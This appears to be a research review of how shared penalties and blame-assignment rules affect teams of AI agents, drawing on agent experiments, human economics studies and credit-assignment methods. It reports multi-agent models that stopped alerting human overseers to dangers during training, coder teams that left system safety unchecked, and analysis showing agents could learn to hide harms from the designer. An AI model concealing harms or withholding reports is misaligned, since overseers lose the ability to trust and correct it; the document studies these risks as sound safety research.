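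The coders in these teams mostly kept to their assigned parts, and nobody had the job of checking the complete program. The volunteer's dilemma is only a partial guide to this behavior, because it predicts that somebody will always act if whoever does so loses nothing by acting, as was the case here.

### Making one agent responsible

Srinivasan and colleagues told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, regardless of which part caused the problem. This did not reliably close the gap. Neither did requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager or having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the complete system.

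Two other changes worked better. In one, the manager named one of the eight coders as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work. The table compares the original team with teams that had a group chat, a safety lead or a safety specification, averaged over the five models. The last column gives the share of the sepsis improvement that testing, discovering harm and attempting repairs accounted for.

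| Change | Sepsis: points gained | Recommender: points gained | Share of sepsis gain accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 | 76% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 | 62% |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 | 84% |

The safety lead and the specification appear to work in different ways. Teams with a lead tested the program more and repaired more of the harm they found. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program or discovered harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious in its own part. Using both was the most reliable remedy. It brought the sepsis teams to about the level of a single agent told to take responsibility for safety. On the recommender, teams with both came within a few points of an ordinary single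 agent for every model except Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained.

The volunteer's dilemma suggests why naming a lead could work better than making everyone responsible. If all eight coders have the same duty, each can still expect another to do the checking, whereas naming one of them settles who should act. But the lead was also specifically assigned to check the finished system, and the experiment doesn't show whether that mattered more than being the only one responsible. Naming a lead was also not enough on its own with Opus 4.1, where it made no difference to the sepsis score.

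Srinivasan and colleagues then gave agents a different task, writing consulting proposals for ten clients. Some requests were harmless, such as reducing waste at a car plant, while others involved predatory lending or evading sanctions. Another language model judged the proposals from teams of 11 or 12 agents running on Opus 4.1 to be less ethical than those from a single agent. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document as well raised it further. Opus 4.7 also showed some gaps, but they were smaller on the other models.

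All these experiments used Anthropic's models and took the single agent's choice as the standard of safe behaviour, although a program that treats more patients inevitably spends more money.

### Agents trained on one collective reward

Srinivasan and colleagues changed the instructions and organisation of trained models. Zarov and colleagues tracked how their Avalon-M1 model's behaviour changed as it learned from its group's total reward. At ten points between training steps 50 and 200, they tested it on games and safety scenarios it had not trained on.

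In a public goods game, the agents contributed about half of their endowment at step 50 and 81% at step 100. Contributions then fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to just over half by the end of training. The agents started each game generously throughout training, but from step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of games, compared with 23% at step 100. When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. Agents trained on a collective reward therefore contributed reliably only when the game provided enforcement.

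They also became more cautious about relying on one another. In a stag hunt, eight agents each chose between a guaranteed 4 tokens for hunting a hare and a larger reward for hunting a stag, which required at least six hunters. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. The agents' written reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward more often but did not become more selfish. The four-agent example with a penalty of 6 is similar, because taking care there is worthwhile only if the others are likely to do the same.

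Other games showed no simple trend towards selfishness. Agents sharing a fishery asked for close to the sustainable amount throughout training, and the fish stock never collapsed. In a contest between two teams, agents spent fewer tokens on harming the other team after step 50, but they never put more than 1% of their tokens into a pool that benefited everyone.

The clearest bystander failure came in a game about a crew of eight with a limited supply of air. Two of them had to leave, and almost certainly die, for the other six to survive. Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200, the air ran out in two of the 30 runs with six or seven agents still aboard. The crew had drawn lots, but most of the agents whose names came up didn't leave, and nobody left in their place. One had offered to go "if the group thinks I should". This game is harder than the volunteer's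 dilemma because leaving is at least as bad for the volunteer as the disaster it would prevent. A self-interested agent would never leave, so the many that did must have had some other reason.

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether agents would report a danger to humans. In one scenario, the agents could take control away from a human committee. In another, engineers were pressured to sign a doctored safety report on a product that could catch fire. In the third, other agents urged them to join a cyberattack so that they could pass an evaluation. The researchers ran each scenario 30 times at each stage of training.

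| Scenario | What the figures count | Step 50 | Steps 165–170 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | runs in which an agent raised a concern with human overseers | 100% | at most 7% | at most 7% |
| Doctored safety report | engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% | 53% |
| Cyberattack | runs in which an agent told the evaluations team | 77% | 0–3% | 0% |

The agents almost always refused to cause the harm themselves. None took control from the committee or joined the attack, and at every stage at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign the report. The agents also usually recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, even after agents had almost stopped reporting. That share fell to 70% at step 200.

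In two of the three scenarios, reporting fell early and never recovered. In the cyberattack scenario, it had fallen to between 0% and 3% by step 150. The agents urging the attack ran on a different version of the model from step 186, so the last results in that scenario are slightly less comparable. In the third scenario, the share of engineers who told the regulator rose from its low point back to 68% at step 190, then fell to 53% at step 200. The difference between the start and end of training was not statistically significant.

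Zarov and colleagues suggest that the decline occurred because training never rewarded agents for reporting anything to people outside the organisation, so the agents learned to concentrate on matters inside it. Their experiments do not isolate the cause, however, and this explanation does not easily account for the recovery among the engineers, since training had not started to reward reporting. There was also no comparable model trained alone on the same tasks, so we can't tell whether the collective reward weakened reporting or whether any long training on tasks that never call for a report would have done the same.

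Neither study tested the effect of a shared penalty. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't penalise anyone for a missed sepsis case, and Zarov and colleagues didn't compare collective rewards with individual ones. A shared penalty for unreported harms would give every agent a reason to want a report made, but the volunteer's dilemma suggests that each agent might still leave the reporting to another. Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding external reports directly.

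## How group members police or protect one another under group penalties

Under a shared penalty, an agent that reports harm caused by its partner is penalized too. It may do better by preventing the harm or helping to hide it. Either would reduce the group's penalties, but hiding the harm doesn't help the people it hurts.

### Heckathorn's theory of collective sanctions

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn developed a theory of how groups respond to collective sanctions in a series of articles from 1988 to 1990. He started from the idea that such a sanction gives each member a regulatory interest, a stake in how the others behave. Suppose that in the four-agent example the penalty is 6 and only one agent is careless, causing harm in a fifth of rounds. Each of its three careful partners then loses 1.2 per round on average. If the designer penalised only the culprit, the partners would lose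 nothing and have no reason to interfere.

A group can comply with the rule, passively accept the penalties or revolt against the authority. In Heckathorn's account, collective sanctions are stable only if members have a strong enough incentive to prefer compliance to both of the other options. Whether they do depends partly on the group's size and cohesion. Members who gain from compliance must also decide whether to act to bring it about.

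Suppose a careful agent can watch its careless partner and press it to take care, and the partner responds half the time. Pressing lowers the agent's average penalty by 0.6 per round, so it is worthwhile if watching and pressing together take less than 0.6 from the agent's reward. Doubling the penalty would double this reduction. But an agent that can't see or influence what its partner is doing gets no reduction, however large the penalty is.

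The other two careful agents would each save 0.6 too, without doing anything, so each has a reason to leave the pressing to someone else. This is second-order free-riding, but Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in enforcing a rule can still be surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in obeying it. He concluded that hypocrisy, meaning pressing others to comply without complying oneself, may help collective action start and continue. For example, if taking care reduced one agent's reward by 3 instead of 1, that agent would stay careless even among careful partners, but it would still save 0.96 per round by persuading a second careless agent to take care.

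Members can also work against the authority by pressing one another to break the rule or keep quiet about offences. Bakker, Dijkstra and Flache (2016), in *Compliant and Oppositional Control in Norm Enforcement Institutions*, distinguish this oppositional control from compliant control, which supports the rule. They point out that group members often disagree about how much each should contribute and how to enforce contributions, so the same group may contain both kinds of pressure.

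Peer pressure can work against the common good even when the authority rewards members for serving it. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* (2006) explores this in computer simulations where rewards can be rival, meaning one member's gain reduces what the others can get. If only the best performer wins a prize, members may press one another to work less. *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* (2008), a mathematical analysis of the same model, adds that some familiar effects may then reverse. A more cohesive group can contribute less, and second-order free-riding can help because members don't bother to enforce the harmful norm.

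A shared penalty isn't rival, since either every member loses or nobody does. But if hiding a harm requires effort from every member, a similar reversal can occur, in which outsiders are safer when some members don't make that effort.

### How one penalty can lead to policing or concealment

Suppose the four agents could agree on one of two arrangements. In the first, each gives up 0.5 per round to watch the others, and as a result all four take care. In the second, all four are careless, but whenever a harm occurs each gives up 0.5 to help hide it. The designer discovers a hidden harm with probability *d*, and then imposes the usual penalty of 6. An agent's average payoff is −1.5 per round with mutual policing and

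−0.59·(0.5 + 6d)

with concealment, where 0.59 is the chance that at least one of four careless agents causes harm.

| What the agents do | Average payoff per agent | Rounds with harm | Rounds with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careless, nothing hidden | −3.54 | 59% | 59% |
| All careful and watching one another | −1.50 | 0% | 0% |
| All careless and hiding harm, half of it discovered | −2.07 | 59% | 30% |
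| All careless and hiding harm, a tenth of it discovered | −0.65 | 59% | 6% |

The agents do better by policing one another than by concealing harms only if the designer discovers more than about 34% of hidden harms. If it discovers 10%, taking care is no longer worthwhile, because the average penalty per harm is only 1.1 for each agent and care would save an agent at most 0.22. The designer could still easily conclude that the group had become careful, because it would see a penalty in only 6% of rounds.

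If the designer still discovers only a tenth of hidden harms, raising the penalty above about 20 makes policing the better arrangement again. But a harsher penalty also gives agents, including careful ones that sometimes have accidents, more reason to hide a harm that has already happened. Hiding it saves each agent 4.9 on average when the penalty is 6, and 18.4 when the penalty is 21.

Under an individual penalty, only the culprit loses if the harm comes to light, so the other three have no reason to give up 0.5 to hide it and nothing to fear from reporting it. A group penalty discourages these three, who are the designer's most useful witnesses, from reporting the harm.

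The conditions that help members police one another also help them cover for one another. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews what makes collusion easier among people and firms. Collusion is easier when a small set of actors meet repeatedly and can see what the others do, when newcomers can't easily join, and when members can detect and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. Mutual policing ought to work best in the same kind of small, stable group with good internal monitoring. The important difference is outside monitoring, since collusion thrives when regulators, auditors and journalists are weak.

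### When a group knows more than the authority

The view quoted earlier, that a group's members are well placed to control an offender, comes from the legal scholar Daryl Levinson's 2003 review of collective sanctions. On his account, the authority can punish the members for this reason alone, without believing that they share the blame.

Chapkovski distinguishes three reasons why group punishment might work. Members may know who broke the rule, or be able to find out easily. They may be able to influence one another in ways the authority can't. An offender may also hold back to spare colleagues the punishment, which requires no policing. If members know who broke the rule but have no power over one another, the authority can punish the offender itself once someone names them. But a shared penalty is a poor way to get members to name the offender unless whoever does so escapes the penalty.

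The designer of a group of artificial agents often has more information than the agents do, because the designer can usually record every message and action while each agent sees only its own part of the work. Levinson's argument is stronger when the records are too long to read or when the agents belong to different owners who don't share their records.

Levinson also argued that in a group with enough solidarity, members have the same incentives whether the authority spreads a sanction evenly or imposes it all on one member chosen at random. For agents that maximise their average return, this is true even without solidarity, as in Miceli and Segerson's comparison of fines. Solidarity matters in human groups because members who care about one another also care about each other's losses. Solidarity presumably also makes them more willing to protect an offender.

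### Experiments in which collective sanctions failed

In Chapkovski's experiment, 108 Columbia University students played the public goods game for 15 rounds in groups of three. Each token in the pot returned half a token to every member. In the versions with peer punishment, a player could spend up to ten tokens on punishing each of the other two members, and each token spent took two from the member punished.

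The table gives the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| | Individual sanctions | Collective sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| No peer punishment | 8.20 | 8.06 |
| Peer punishment | 11.35 | 10.03 |

Peer punishment raised contributions under both individual and collective sanctions, but it was no more effective under collective ones. When members could punish one another, contributions were significantly lower under collective than under individual sanctions. When they couldn't, contributions were about the same. The significance test is weak evidence because it pooled repeated decisions by the same people, and the two versions with peer punishment involved only about 19 groups. A regression that accounted for repeated decisions found no significant overall difference between individual and collective sanctions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that collective sanctions didn't help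 than that they did harm.

The penalty was also too small to deter a self-interested player. Giving the required 11 tokens reduced a player's own earnings by 5.5, whereas the fine of 7, applied in a third of rounds, reduced them by an average of 2.3. The fine likewise gave members little extra reason to police one another. A partner who gave 11 tokens instead of none already raised each other member's earnings by 5.5, and collective sanctions added at most 2.3 in expected fines avoided. Chapkovski's result is therefore better evidence about mild collective sanctions than about severe ones.

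Most participants judged the collective rule unfair, and those who thought their rule was fairer contributed more. Chapkovski suggests that this disapproval explains why the rule failed. But participants rated fairness after the game, so some may have judged the rule by how well their group had done.

People caught under collective sanctions tended to contribute more in the next round, while those caught under individual sanctions contributed less. With peer punishment available, men gave an average of 14.7 tokens under collective sanctions and 10.0 under individual ones, while women gave 8.1 and 12.0 respectively. Chapkovski did not set out to study this gender difference, and with so few people in each version, it could easily be due to chance.

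A climate-change game gives better evidence of how people react when they pay for someone else's failure. Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, gave students at German universities €40 each and put them in groups of nine. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. The group's target was €180, so a fair share was €2 per player per round. If the group fell short, all members lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%.

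In 22 of the groups, the nine players formed three subgroups of three, with no extra reward for meeting a target. In 12 of these groups, a subgroup could vote to fine another. Each fine cost every member of the voting subgroup €0.50 and every member of the fined subgroup €2. Fines came out of a separate allowance, so they didn't reduce the money players could contribute. Groups that could impose fines did so about nine times over the ten rounds, but contributed no more than groups that couldn't.

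Milinski and Marotzke traced this to the fair players in the fined subgroups. They looked at the first time a subgroup received a fine after one member had given nothing and the other two had given €2. The two fair players then gave an average of €1.97 per round, compared with €2.37 for players in the same position in groups without fines. The fair players kept contributing but no longer made up for the member who gave too little, which offset whatever the fines gained from the free-riders.

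A fine from one subgroup had no clear effect on what the fined subgroup contributed in the next round. When both of the other subgroups fined it, contributions rose, but only briefly. Members could not fine the free-rider in their own subgroup, so the design left out the mechanism that Heckathorn and Levinson rely on. The results show what can happen when an authority penalises people who can do nothing about the offence.

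Collective rewards did better in the same study. When members could earn up to €8 each if their subgroup reached its part of the target, groups collected more than €180 on average. But Milinski and Marotzke compared these groups with undivided groups of nine, so some of the improvement could come from dividing the groups.

The effect of group punishment may also depend on who imposes it. In an unpublished 2007 experiment by the political scientist Eric Dickson, one member of each five-person group acted as the authority and could punish the others collectively. According to Chapkovski's summary, punishment raised cooperation slightly and briefly when the authority earned more from higher contributions, and reduced it when the authority's interests conflicted with the group's. Duell, Mengel and colleagues object in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023) that Dickson's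 experiment can't show whether collective punishment helped, because it had no comparison group without it.

### Group penalties that worked

Duell and colleagues found that collective punishment can work well if the group decides on it in advance. Participants played 50 rounds in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens per round and contributed all or none of them, and each contribution paid 10 tokens to every member. Players learned the exact total contributed, but their information about who had contributed was wrong 40% of the time.

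In the main version, each player first voted on whether to punish the whole group automatically if anyone failed to contribute. The computer then applied one player's vote, chosen at random. The punishment took 20 tokens from each player. Contributing reduces a player's own payoff by 10, so under this rule it is worthwhile if the other three contribute. If any of them doesn't, everyone is punished anyway, and a player who contributes just loses another 10. The rule creates the same two equilibria as the four-agent example with a penalty of 6.

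By the last ten rounds, 62% to 66% of players were contributing in this version, depending on which groups the analysis includes. The share was 34% without punishment and 30% when a randomly chosen member decided after each round whether to punish everyone. A self-interested member would never punish the group, because they would be punished too. When players instead committed in advance to punishing individuals, 50% contributed, but they often punished people who had contributed because their information was unreliable.

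Groups that vote for punishment may be more cooperative to begin with. Picking one vote at random avoids this problem because it lets researchers compare groups with equal support for the rule.

| Members who voted for the rule | Contributed when the rule applied | Contributed when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 43% |
| 3 | 92% | 56% |

The difference was statistically significant with two or three supporters, but not with one. With a single supporter, groups earned slightly less under the rule than without it because they contributed too rarely to avoid the punishment. Across this version as a whole, groups earned less than groups with no punishment in the first half of the experiment, and earned more only later. A group may therefore take heavy losses while it learns to coordinate.

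Duell and colleagues think having a say in the decision made the punishment acceptable. They contrast their results with a 1997 experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter, in which the experimenters imposed a similar rule and contributions declined. But players also learned from the vote, before making their choices, whether punishment would follow, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Duell and colleagues' penalty was also much larger relative to the cost of complying than Chapkovski's, which could explain a good part of the difference between those two experiments' results.

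The strongest evidence that group penalties can work comes from experiments on pollution. When fertiliser runs off many farms into one river, a regulator can measure the pollution in the river but can't trace it to a farm. One solution is an ambient tax, which charges every farm according to the total. If total pollution is *z* and the allowed level is *z₀*, each farm pays

τ·(z − z₀) when z is above z₀, and nothing otherwise.

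The rate τ equals the damage done by one more unit of pollution, so a farm that emits an extra unit pays for all the damage it adds, even though the other farms pay the same amount too. As long as pollution is above the allowed level, the charge for an extra unit doesn't depend on what the other farms do, unlike the value of taking care under the fixed penalty in the four-agent example.

In *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality*, Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer tested this tax in the laboratory alongside a version that reduced participants' subsidies instead. Both brought pollution close to the best level for society. In theory, the subsidy version could also leave a group stuck at high pollution, because a farm can't lose more than its subsidy. Once pollution is high enough that the whole subsidy is gone, a farm gains nothing by cutting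 its emissions slightly. In the experiment, the subsidy version still worked as well as the tax.

Palm-Forster and colleagues also addressed the complaint that group penalties punish the innocent. They let participants keep their whole subsidy if they installed a pollution-reducing technology that the regulator could verify. Many more participants installed it, but pollution fell no further, and society was worse off because they had chosen an unnecessarily expensive way to reduce it. Such a guarantee makes a shared penalty fairer, but it also leads participants to choose verifiable measures over more cost-effective ones.

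Other experiments suggest that the form of the group penalty matters. In *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005) found an ambient tax very efficient and a group fine fairly efficient. A scheme that also paid a subsidy when pollution was below the target reduced social welfare compared with no regulation, and its effect was very unreliable. In *A framed field experiment on collective enforcement mechanisms with Ethiopian farmers*, Reichhuber, Camacho and Requate (2009) tested collective taxes on farmers who harvest honey from a mountain forest. A high tax worked best at limiting the harvest, while a combined tax and subsidy may have led the farmers to collude tacitly.

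Such a subsidy invites collusion. If four members each receive 1 for every unit below the target, the group earns 4 for a reduction worth only 1 to society, so the members can profit by cutting back much further than is worthwhile for society. A designer who rewarded every agent for each harm below the usual number could likewise end up with a group that does very little work.

As Palm-Forster and colleagues report, an experiment by Cason and Gangadharan found that formal group penalties were significantly more effective at meeting pollution targets than informal peer sanctions. Group penalties can therefore work without mutual policing, because members have a direct reason to behave well if the penalty is large enough and each member's own conduct changes it.

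### What may carry over to learning agents

Findings that follow from the payoffs alone are the most likely to carry over to learning agents. Under the rule in Duell and colleagues' experiment, learning agents would face the same two equilibria as the students and could get stuck in the bad one in the same way. An ambient tax should give them a better signal than a fixed penalty, because the tax varies with what each agent does. Agents that maximise their average reward would also have no reason to comply with Chapkovski's fine.

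Incentives to monitor carry over only if an agent can observe its partners and change what they do, for example by blocking an action or reducing a reward. Even then, policing may be hard to learn. In the four-agent example, getting a careless partner to take care saves an agent at most 1.2 per round, and the saving comes later, through the partner's behaviour.

Concealment may be easier to learn. If a harm has already occurred and the designer would discover only a tenth of hidden harms, hiding it immediately leaves each agent 4.9 better off on average. The agents don't have to agree on a plan or understand that they are deceiving anyone. If leaving a harm out of a report tends to avoid a penalty, training makes the omission more likely. The experiments with people offer little guidance because in those of Chapkovski, Duell and colleagues, and Milinski and Marotzke, the computer recorded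 contributions exactly, so participants could not hide anything.

The fair players in the climate game seem to have held back contributions out of resentment. The fines didn't reduce the budgets they could contribute from, and holding back made them more likely to lose everything. A standard learning agent doesn't act out of resentment, and when it is penalized for a partner's harms, the resulting changes to its policy cancel out over many episodes. Agents built on language models are harder to predict because they learned from human writing and might imitate a person who feels unfairly treated.

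A group penalty can work even when people resent it. Chapkovski describes an experiment by Fatas and colleagues in which one randomly chosen member could be excluded from sharing the common pot if the group contributed too little. Participants considered the procedure unfair, but cooperation rose significantly. The risk of exclusion grew with the number of members who broke the rule, so each member had a direct incentive to comply.

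Idowu and colleagues propose countering concealment with a method from competition law, where the first firm to confess to a cartel can escape punishment. The European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, but MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Under the proposal, the first AI agent to report and hand over the relevant logs would receive immunity, and agents that reported later would receive less leniency.

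In the four-agent example, an agent that keeps quiet about a hidden harm expects to lose 0.6 if its partners also keep quiet, and 6 if one of them reports it. If it reports first, it loses nothing. But if the culprit can claim immunity too, an agent could be careless, report every harm it caused and never receive a penalty. The designer would have to restrict immunity to agents that didn't cause the harm, which is possible only if it can tell from the logs who did.

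## Working out each agent's share of the blame

A designer with good records can ask how the outcome would have changed if one agent had acted differently, and penalise that agent accordingly. The designer then doesn't have to choose between penalising everyone and naming a single culprit.

### Comparing the outcome with what might have happened

The difference reward is the team's outcome minus the outcome it would have had if agent *i* had taken a default action:

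D_i = G(a) − G(a_−i, d_i).

G(a) is the team's return from the joint action *a*, a_−i is the other agents' actions, and d_i is agent i's default action, such as taking care. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rule to 2001 work by Wolpert and Tumer.

If every agent loses 6 for each harm that anyone causes, the other agents' harms appear in both terms and cancel out. This removes the noise that their harms add to a common signal, so an agent can learn the value of being careful as quickly in a large group as in a small one.

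The second term doesn't depend on what agent *i* did, so the action that maximizes D_i also maximizes G. The difference reward therefore leaves the agents' incentives unchanged while making learning easier. So in the four-agent example, where the designer applies only one penalty per round, all four could still get stuck being careless.

In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, which replaces the default action with the agent's average behaviour:

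A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b)·Q(s, (a_−i, b)).

Q is a neural network's estimate of the team's return in situation *s*. The counterfactual baseline is the sum of these estimates over every action *b* the agent could have taken, each weighted by its probability π_i(b). Suppose the network predicts −6 if the agent is careless and 0 if it is careful, and the agent is careful half the time. The baseline is −3, and subtracting it gives carelessness a score of −3 and care a score of 3. The designer doesn't have to choose a default action or rerun anything, but the scores depend on the accuracy of the network's predictions. The sum also has to include every possible action, which is impossible when an action is a whole message from a language model.

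### One harm with two careless agents

Suppose agents 1 and 2 are careless in the same round while agents 3 and 4 are careful. If either agent's carelessness was enough to cause the harm, changing only one agent's action would not have prevented it, so neither receives a penalty under the difference reward. If the harm required both to be careless, either could have prevented it, so each receives the full penalty of 6.

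The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain or loss, avoids both results. Let v(S) be the penalty that would have followed if the agents in group S had acted as they did and everyone else had taken care. Agent *i*'s share is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include *i*, and |S| is the number of agents in it. This is the same as adding the agents one at a time, charging each for the increase in the penalty when it joins, and averaging over all possible orders. When either careless agent is enough, whichever joins first pays 6 and the other pays nothing. When the harm needs both, whichever joins second pays 6. Each comes first in half the orders, so each pays 3 in both cases.

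| Arrangement | Either agent was enough | The harm needed both |
|---|---|---|
| Shared penalty | all four agents pay 6 | all four agents pay 6 |
| Difference reward | nobody pays | agents 1 and 2 pay 6 each |
| Shapley value | agents 1 and 2 pay 3 each | agents 1 and 2 pay 3 each |

In the original example, where each careless agent causes harm with probability 0.2, the Shapley value also gives agents more reason to take care, because a careful agent is never penalized. When an agent has three careless partners, taking care lowers its expected penalty by 0.89, compared with 0.61 under the shared penalty. The penalty needed to remove the careless equilibrium falls from about 9.8 to 6.8, and in a group of twenty it falls from 347 to about 20. But the designer now has to know which agents caused the harm.

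### Properties that conflict

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) sets out what a blame rule should do when agents act over many steps. It measures the team's loss as the gap between the team's expected return and the best return the team could have achieved. Its version of the difference reward, called marginal contribution, compares an agent's behaviour with the best the agent could have done given how the others behaved. It also proposes a new rule, average participation.

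| Property | What it requires | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | total blame never exceeds the team's loss | no | yes | yes |
| Efficiency | total blame equals the team's loss | no | yes | no |
| Rationality | no subgroup pays more than it could have saved | no | no | no |
| Symmetry | agents that matter equally pay equally | yes | yes | yes |
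| Invariance | an agent that makes no difference pays nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| Performance monotonicity | an agent never pays more for behaving in a way that is as good or better for the team | yes | no | weaker version |

Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule for assigning blame can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. Suppose a pipe leaks and the team loses 6 because agent 1 doesn't repair it and agent 2 doesn't close a valve. Either agent could have prevented the loss, so symmetry and efficiency require each to take the blame for 3. Now suppose agent 1 also locks the valve, so that agent 2 can't close it. Agent 2 can no longer make any difference, so agent 1 must take the blame for all 6. But agent 2 wasn't going to close the valve anyway, so locking it did no further damage, and performance monotonicity requires agent 1 to take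 the same blame in both cases.

This matters if agents learn from the blame they receive. If locking the valve also slowed the leak and reduced the loss to 5, the Shapley value would assign agent 1 a blame of 5 for locking it and 3 for leaving it open. Agent 1 would then learn to choose the worse action because a partner would share the blame. A similar problem appeared in a simulation where two agents steered one vehicle-like actor and the second could take a penalty to override the first. The second agent received the least blame when it acted on an accurate model of its partner under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value.

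Average participation calculates, for every possible subgroup, how much the team would have gained if that subgroup had behaved as well as possible. It divides each gain equally among the members who can affect the outcome, then averages over the subgroups. In the example with two careless agents, it assigns each agent 0.8 if either one alone was enough to cause the harm, and 2.4 if it took both. The total never exceeds the full blame, which is 6 here, but in this example it falls well short.

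Uncertainty about the agents' behaviour creates another trade-off, between blaming agents too much and too little. When Triantafyllou and colleagues calculated Shapley values from a best guess about that behaviour, agents typically received too much blame, and the excess grew as the guess became less reliable. When they instead assigned each agent the least blame consistent with the evidence, no agent received too much, but the total fell as the uncertainty grew. Agents that escape penalties for bad behaviour have less reason to improve.

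Some harms are clearly the fault of a group even though hardly any blame falls on each member. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen who share a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. All of them overfish because each expects at least ten others to. No single fisherman could have changed much, so a rule that considers them separately blames each very little. The paper instead bases the group's blame on how easily its members could have coordinated, then divides that blame among them using the Shapley value. The fishermen deserve a lot of blame if they could have agreed on a fine for overfishing, but little if they had no common language.

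They also consider how much a member would have to give up to act differently. In their example of a committee that wrongly rejects a bill, a member who would have given up 2,000 to change her vote has a blame score of 0.073, compared with 0.120 for one who would have given up 500. They note an objection from the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how its ingredients combine. On that view, no rule can divide all of the group's blame among its members.

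### When nobody is responsible, or several agents are

Another approach determines only whether an agent is responsible, not how responsible it is. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. If the harm required both agents to be careless, both are responsible, which is diffusion of responsibility in the formal sense. If either agent's carelessness was enough, neither could have prevented the harm alone, leaving a responsibility gap in which nobody is responsible.

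*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* uses the death penalty to illustrate a responsibility gap. In many US states, a clemency board and the governor must both support a prisoner's petition to stop an execution. If both refuse and the state executes an innocent prisoner, neither the board nor the governor could have prevented the death alone.

Making agents act in turn can close a gap, but the order affects who is responsible. In another example from the article, a dance team will be disqualified unless its one woman, Ann, wears the same colour as at least one of its two men. If all three choose at the same time and pick different colours, nobody is responsible. If Ann chooses first, each man could have matched her, so both are responsible. If she chooses last, she alone is responsible.

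In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study decisions in which agents act in turn and see all earlier moves. They prove that a process with two agents avoids diffusion only if one of them is a dictator, able to bring about any outcome from the start. With more than two agents, the process must at some point give one agent full control of the decision, which they call an elected dictatorship. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) studies gaps, where nobody is responsible for an outcome. In its example of a nuclear launch, if an officer refuses to turn a key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch. Again, only elected dictatorships avoid gaps if everyone can see what has happened so far.

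Naumov and Tao point out that a secret majority vote avoids diffusion of responsibility without a dictator. But it leaves a responsibility gap, because no single voter could have guaranteed a different result.

The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments resembled an elected dictator, since the manager chose one coder and let it change any file. The theorem doesn't imply that such an agent will prevent more harm, only that responsibility for the decision is clear. Checking a large system for gaps or diffusion is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP, so no fast general method exists unless P equals NP.

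### Rerunning a language-model team

With physical robots, a designer usually has to estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Teams of language models that communicate through text can be easier to study, because a computer can replace an earlier message and rerun the conversation from that point.

Chen and colleagues built a training method, C3, on this idea. At each message, it samples several alternatives and continues the conversation from each one several times. A message's credit is the average reward that followed it minus the average for the other alternatives. In a team of two, rankings based on four continuations per alternative had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings based on 16 fresh continuations. The correlation between two sets of 16 was only slightly higher, at 0.73. A network trained to predict the rewards reached 0.29.

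Pairs of models trained with C3 to solve mathematics problems reached 82.8% on a set of 500, compared with 74.5% for pairs trained by giving all messages in a run the same score. Each method used the same number of runs. On easier school problems, both reached 93.4%. In a test with longer answers, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO because it reruns only the part of a conversation that follows each replaced message.

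Reruns were less informative about early messages in longer chains. When Chen and colleagues split the continuations for a team's first message into two halves, the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. In the longest chain, the choice of first message hardly affected the final result. The method also requires a record of everything that influences later steps. Restoring the text doesn't undo an email that an agent has sent or a change it has made to an outside database.

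Removing an agent altogether is simpler. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner and its workers on a mix of the team's result, each agent's credit and whether its tool calls worked. A worker's credit is the team's score minus the score after masking that worker's output. Because the method removes only one worker at a time, it is a difference reward, although Li and colleagues call it Shapley-based. If two workers each found the same crucial fact, neither would receive credit.

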